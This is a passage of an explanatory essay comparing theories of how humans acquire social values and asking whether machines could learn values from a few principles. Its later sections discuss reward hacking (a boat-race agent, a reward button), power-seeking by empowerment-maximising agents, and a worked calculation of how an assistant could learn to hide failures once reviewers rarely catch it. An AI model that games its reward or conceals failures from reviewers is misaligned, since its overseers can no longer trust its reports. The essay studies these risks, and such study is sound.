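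Byrnes's theory predicts that social instincts can respond directly to what another person seems to feel, but not to what they see or think. Nina's hypothalamus can interpret signs that Omar feels pleasure, pain or arousal, but it can't use the fact that he is looking at a saxophone, because it has no innate way to interpret saxophones. Evidence of an innate reaction to another person's beliefs, apart from any feelings that go with them, would count against the theory.

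Rats provide some evidence for a simpler kind of social reward. In one experiment, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. In another, they freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. Byrnes admits that neither result requires his circuit, because a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

His theory offers a possible answer to Sutskever's question about how social desires could evolve so quickly. Animals have long needed to know when they are being watched. A hiding mouse should run once a fox looks at it, so circuits that detect attention may be much older than any desire to be admired. Evolution might only have had to connect some of these circuits to reward.

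Byrnes and Turner agree that genes can't point directly to most learned concepts, but Byrnes's account still includes many innate parts. Nina needs detectors for several signs of other people, control over her attention, predictors in the right places, and a way to tell friends from enemies. The addressing problem shows that these innate parts have to be crude, but a brain could still have many of them.

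### What would a good friend do?

Beren Millidge, who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, gives language and culture a much larger role. He proposes that most human values are abstractions people learn largely from what others say, and that innate drives affect these values only loosely.

In his account, Nina often hears people say that good friends share, keep secrets and stick up for each other. Her cortex learns to predict what people will say and do, and the concept of a good friend helps because it explains much of their behaviour. She can learn the concept this way even if nobody rewards her for it.

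The concept then gains a positive value in two ways. Nina's parents and classmates reward her for behaving like a good friend. Her brain also gives similar concepts similar values, so the good feelings she has learned to attach to words such as "kind" and "good" spread to friendship. Millidge thinks this also explains why logically unrelated political opinions often go together. People hear them together so often that their brains start to represent them as similar, and approval of one spreads to the other.

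Finally, Nina can use the concept to make a plan. When she isn't hungry, tired or in pain, her basic rewards give her little guidance. She can then ask herself what a good friend would do and act on the answer. Millidge suggests that the cortex also sends signals back to the brain's reward system, so that acting like a good friend can become rewarding in itself.

In Millidge's account, only the basic bodily rewards, the reward-learning circuits and some general dispositions are innate. This account does better than a list of drives at explaining why values differ between cultures and why a conversation or a book can change them. Many values, such as loyalty to a country, also seem hard to acquire without language.

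But the idea that language produces social values has trouble explaining why some social motives are so reliable. Rats help their companions and mice seek company without language, so language can't be the origin of those motives. If children with very little access to language still came to care about approval and fairness in the usual way, that would be strong evidence against the idea. Nina could learn from conversation that people consider approval good, but that doesn't explain why the word "good" should motivate her. Millidge answers that the reward system attached positive feelings to the word, so his theory also needs rewards to start the process.

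The three accounts are therefore less opposed than they first appear, and Millidge acknowledges taking many of his ideas from Byrnes and shard theory. A smile could be rewarding because of Byrnes's circuit, strengthen Nina's habits as shard theory describes, and give value to concepts she has learned from language. But it matters a lot how much each process contributes. If most of her values come from culture, we could explain many of them without a long list of social drives, whereas if Byrnes is right, culture gives those drives more specific objects but can't replace them.

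### Do heritable values have their own genes?

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who questioned Cannell about universal learning, criticises shard theory in *The heritability of human values*. He disputes Pope and Turner's claim that human values are not "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives". His evidence comes from behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people.

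Researchers in that field often compare identical twins, who have almost exactly the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their values, genes may be the reason. A simple estimate of heritability is

h² = 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between twins for some trait. Suppose a questionnaire measures how much people care about tradition, and the correlation is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 0.4, which means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in that group. It doesn't mean that 40% of one person's love of tradition comes from their genes. The estimate also assumes that identical twins don't have more similar experiences than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

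Twin studies find that genes account for some of the variation in political attitudes. Genes could affect someone's politics without encoding anything about political parties, by influencing how anxious, curious or sociable the person is. Those traits would then affect which ideas and people they find appealing.

The same could be true of Nina's concern for approval. Suppose children's scores for this concern are the sum of two independent numbers, one that depends on genes and has a variance of 0.4, and one that depends on experience and has a variance of 0.6. Heritability is then 0.4, whether the genetic number represents the strength of a hard-wired love of approval or only how strongly a child's brainstem reacts to eye contact.

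Turner makes a similar argument about mathematical ability, which is partly heritable even though our distant ancestors had no reason to evolve a talent for algebra. Genes may affect this ability indirectly, by changing how quickly some parts of the brain learn or how their neurons are initially connected.

A trait can also have very low heritability even though it is under strong genetic control. For example, genes build two eyes in almost everyone, and when someone has only one, the cause is usually an injury. Similarly, if everyone inherited an equally strong drive for approval, its heritability would be zero, even if genes specified every detail of it. Twin studies measure the causes of differences between people, so they can't tell us how much of a shared human value genes specify.

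Miller is right that genes must have lasting effects on what people value, but a learning theory can allow for that. A reply to *The heritability of human values* points out that the reward function changes with age, as when sex drive increases at puberty. In his replies to readers of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes usually prefers to explain personality differences between adults from the same culture by the strength of their innate drives rather than by their childhoods. He says this is mostly because of research on heritability, though with several caveats.

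The evidence that genes encode values directly would be stronger if genetic differences changed one value, such as respect for property, without affecting the drives, temperament or abilities that contribute to other values. Researchers would still need to know how the genes had that effect before concluding that they encoded the value.

### Wanting what you understand

If any of these accounts is roughly right, values and capabilities share concepts as well as a learning signal. Nina can't want Omar's approval without a concept of Omar and some idea of what approval is, so her value is made partly of things she knows. She used the same concepts to predict his behavior before she cared what he thought.

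Her values can therefore change as her understanding improves. At seven, she may think that Omar approves of her whenever he smiles. By twelve, she has learned that people sometimes smile to be polite, so she wants something more specific, such as for him to choose to spend time with her when he has other options. Her innate detectors may not have changed, but her wish for approval now depends on a better model of his mind.

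Caring about fairness depends even more on what a person knows. A small child can object to getting less cake than her brother. To care about fair wages or a fair trial, she has to understand work, money, evidence and the interests of people she has never met. Without those concepts, no amount of reward could teach her to value fair trials.

But concepts don't produce values by themselves. EVR, the accountant with frontal lobe damage, knew the rules of social life and still didn't follow them. Nina could become very good at predicting what pleases Omar and use that skill only to get his biscuits. Better knowledge makes new values possible, but whether she acquires them also depends on what her brain rewards.

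Learned values can also survive large changes in knowledge. Turner gives the example of learning that animals are made of cells. A child who loves her dog doesn't usually stop loving it when she learns this, even though her genes presumably can't detect the discovery and adjust her values to it. On Byrnes's account, one reason may be that the dog still looks, sounds and feels the same, so it keeps triggering the detectors and predictors that made her care about it. She also keeps her concept of the dog and adds the new fact to it.

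## Could a machine learn values from a few principles?

A machine that has read millions of stories about friendship knows a good deal about what pleases a boy like Omar, but this gives it no reason to please him. The 2024 commenter's hope is that a few simple mechanisms could supply the reason. Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Brains get their values from a few simple, general mechanisms.
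2. Machines can have mechanisms of the same kind.
3. So a machine can learn human-like values without anyone writing them out in detail.
4. Because the machine would learn those values along with its skills, it is less likely to end up deceiving people in pursuit of some other goal.

Step 1 is fairly plausible for the brain's learning rule but doubtful for its reward function. Even if it were true of both, the later steps could still fail.

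### Short programs can be hard to find

Machines already have something like the brain's learning rule. In 2013, the AI company DeepMind built a system that learned to play Atari games. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, calls it partly an echo of dopamine-based learning. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, which determine what a system learns to do.

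Machines can also pursue empowerment, though earlier programs managed this only in simple worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) offers a way to turn methods for learning skills into methods for seeking empowerment, and reports interesting behaviour in complex, open-ended settings.

But nobody has written a reward function that reliably makes a powerful learner kind. Even if a short one exists, it may be very hard to find. A 100-bit program is only about as long as a dozen typed characters, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such programs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Actual testing would be much slower, because an engineer would have to train an agent with each program and see how it turned out.

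Engineers don't search blindly, and Byrnes wants to copy an answer that evolution has already found. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he predicts that AI research will eventually return from language models to agents that learn mainly from reward. He wants researchers to work out which reward functions, if any, would stop such agents from ruthlessly seeking power. He regards human social instincts as apparent proof that some would, though he says in *Reward Function Design* that he doesn't fully understand how those instincts do it.

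The proof is weaker than it looks. Most people aren't ruthless, but most also depend on others who could punish them. Some of the few who escaped that dependence, such as absolute rulers, were very ruthless. A powerful machine might not depend on others in this way either.

Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He expects this kind of research to need huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not tell us how to steer a superintelligent machine.

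### Sugar, drugs and a boat race

Human appetites show how a capable learner can exploit a fixed reward function. For most of human history, sweetness was a fairly good sign of nutritious food. Then people learned to refine sugar and could get the reward without most of the nutrition. Chen and Macosko say that addictive drugs, sedentary entertainment and social media exploit innate drives in a similar way.

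They compare people to caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day. The plants that caribou eat respond to temperature instead, so climate change has caused a mismatch between the migration and the plants' growth. Caribou did nothing to cause their mismatch, but people caused their own by inventing refined sugar. Separating sweetness from nutrition took considerable skill, so greater capability made the flaw in the reward function worse.

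AI researchers call this reward hacking. In Chen and Macosko's example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned that it could score more by circling endlessly to collect power-ups than by winning the race. Byrnes, in *reward button alignment*, imagines programmers who connect an AI's reward function to a button on a wall. He expects a brain-like AI to want someone to press the button, much as a person who has tried an addictive drug a few times wants more. A button is about as simple as a reward function can be, so simplicity alone isn't enough to give a machine the values we want.

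People don't always give in to such rewards, though. Many who have heard about heroin never try it, partly because they care about things it would ruin. The patients in the Copenhagen semaglutide trial sought help to reduce their urge to drink. Learned values can therefore compete with a reward. They might protect a machine too, but only if it acquired them before it found the button.

Chen and Macosko think evolution protected animals with many opposing drives, and that AI systems lack objectives this rich. Someone who keeps eating sweets eventually feels full, sick or embarrassed, whereas the boat had no opposing drive to stop it circling. This is sensible, but people addicted to drugs also have all the usual human drives, so a rich reward function can't be a complete solution. It also does little to support the commenter's argument, since it means giving a machine many principles instead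 of a few.

### The same instincts in another body

Even if engineers copied the human reward function, a machine that ran it could learn different values, because its body and upbringing would be different. A mouse's need for company responds partly to soft touch, so engineers would have to choose a substitute for a machine without skin. Nina learned to want approval from a few children she saw every day. A machine that talked to a million strangers a day might learn to want something else, such as to make a good first impression.

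Byrnes thinks a perfect computer emulation of his brain would have his values. In the comments on *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, one reader objected that a digital copy would need less love and care because it wouldn't die so easily. The reader added that the same person would have different values on a steady drip of cocaine, or in a culture of cannibals rather than Shakers, a celibate Christian sect. Byrnes replied that cocaine works by changing the brain, so the example supports his view. He also pointed out that people who have been paralysed all their lives can still love.

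Byrnes is probably right about an exact copy of an adult brain, at least to begin with, because it would contain everything the adult had learned. But the commenter's argument is about a machine that starts with only the generators and has to learn the rest. The cannibals and the Shakers are a serious problem for that machine because the same generators can produce either set of values. Engineers would therefore have to design the machine's childhood as well as its reward function.

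Human-like values also include cruelty. In Byrnes's theory, the circuit that rewards Nina when a friend is happy also rewards her when a bully is miserable. He therefore wants to give machines only "the better parts" of human social instincts.

Keeping only those parts may be hard. In the simplified formula for Byrnes's circuit, an engineer could replace every negative friendship score with zero, so that the machine would never find anyone's misery rewarding. But Byrnes has also suggested that people may begin to punish others because they see them as enemies. A machine that couldn't see anyone as an enemy might be kinder than people but less willing to stand up to a cheat. And once engineers choose which instincts to keep, they are specifying values again, though in less detail than if they wrote out everything people care about.

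### Would it be enough to empower people?

Cannell's proposal avoids most of these choices. He argues that a safe AI only has to empower people, who could then choose their own goals, so it doesn't need a detailed model of human values. In his design, a selfish AI predicts the future and picks the plan that most increases its own empowerment. An altruistic AI does the same for other people's empowerment. He takes this similarity as a sign that the two would be equally practical to build, but it also means that a small mistake about whose empowerment counts could turn one into the other.

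Critics worry that an agent built around empowerment will seek power. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that it might do so even when power doesn't help it get any other reward. If two regions offer the same immediate reward but one gives the agent more control, an agent that seeks empowerment will pick that one, whereas an agent that cares only about the immediate reward will have no preference. Their argument is purely theoretical, and it concerns an agent that seeks its own empowerment. Cannell wants a machine to seek humans' empowerment, but he expects it will probably need some drive for its own empowerment too, to start learning.

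Empowering one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each tried to reach goals, and boxes could block their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

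They used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four types of assistant:

| What the assistant could do | Layouts where maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander | Layouts where inferring the user's goal did so |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

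In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner at the start. The assistant could have moved the box, but learned to leave it there because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

The results give Cannell some support, because empowerment did much less damage than goal inference when the assistant was powerful, though the differences for the two weaker assistants weren't statistically significant. But the researchers suspect the damage was smaller partly because the assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had little reason to freeze the bystander. When they trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander did better but the user reached fewer goals. The definition of empowerment doesn't specify how much each person's power should count, so someone still has to decide what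 is fair.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the standard measure also ignores the limits of human reasoning. Someone at a safe with a six-digit lock can physically enter any code, including the right one, so the measure counts opening the safe as one of their options even if they don't know the code.

If an AI company avoids the calculation by asking people whether the AI has helped them, an assistant that learns from their ratings could come to please people in ways that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

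### Could a machine learn to lie before it learned to care?

According to step 4, learning values and skills together makes deception less likely. The human brain fits this claim poorly, because people probably learn their values and skills together, at least in part, and they also learn to lie. Marblestone lists social deception among the things that human learning reliably produces.

Shared learning may help for a while and then stop helping. Suppose an assistant fails at a task. If it admits this, it gets a reward of 0. If it hides the failure, it gets 1 when the reviewer misses it and −2 when the reviewer notices. If d is the chance that the reviewer notices, the average reward for hiding a failure is

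(1 − d) − 2d = 1 − 3d

If a clumsy assistant hides its failures and gets caught half the time, it will earn an average of −0.5, so it will learn to admit them. If it becomes skilful enough to get caught only a tenth of the time, hiding them will earn an average of 0.7, and the assistant will learn to lie under the same reward function.

The commenter could reply that by then the assistant may have come to care about honesty, and so will never try to hide anything. This is the best argument for step 4, and some people do turn down a drug they have never tried. But the assistant might have learned only to avoid getting caught. The two assistants would behave identically while they were too clumsy to hide things well, so we couldn't tell from their early honesty which one we had.

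Cannell says that if almost every goal gives an AI reasons to seek power, we won't be able to tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one by its words and actions alone. He uses the same idea about power to simplify human values, so the commenter can't easily accept that simplification without also accepting this problem.

A machine's values could be intertwined with its skills and still be bad. If replacing its goals would ruin its skills, bad values would be hard to fix, just as good values would be hard to corrupt.

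Millidge draws the more modest conclusion that research on how people acquire values could suggest better methods for giving an AI goals. He thinks the method and the goal can't always be cleanly separated, whereas many researchers hope to find a method that works for any goal and choose the goal afterward. Since he thinks people get most of their values from language, he expects an AI trained on human writing to learn similar concepts of right and wrong. But EVR's case shows that knowing such concepts isn't enough. Engineers would still have to make the AI act on them and keep it from finding loopholes in them as it became more capable.

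### Turning up a value in a language model

Researchers can test directly whether a language model's values and abilities change together. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, studied ten values, such as benevolence and power. For each, they averaged a model's internal activity over answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity as it wrote. Larger multiples made the model express the value more strongly on a questionnaire but do worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers therefore used the largest multiples that lowered its MMLU score by less than 5 points. Some of the components involved also affected how well the model followed instructions, even in translation. So one can change the values a model expresses without losing much ability,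 but this method didn't separate the two completely. A large enough change to a model's activity in any direction might disrupt it, though, so the lower scores don't prove that values and knowledge depend on the same mechanisms.

A language model is also a limited comparison with a brain. Expressing benevolence on a questionnaire is very different from lastingly caring about anyone. The model has no body to keep alive, and it learns mostly by predicting text. Chen and Macosko point out that developers usually add human preferences afterwards, by training the finished network on people's judgments of its answers. This often lowers its scores on some tests even as people find it safer and more useful. In an animal, hunger and the need for company affect learning from early on. Marblestone adds that an AI's knowledge stays fixed after training, whereas brains keep learning. He says that if language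 models can reach general intelligence anyway, Byrnes's theory of the brain won't tell us much about how to make them safe.
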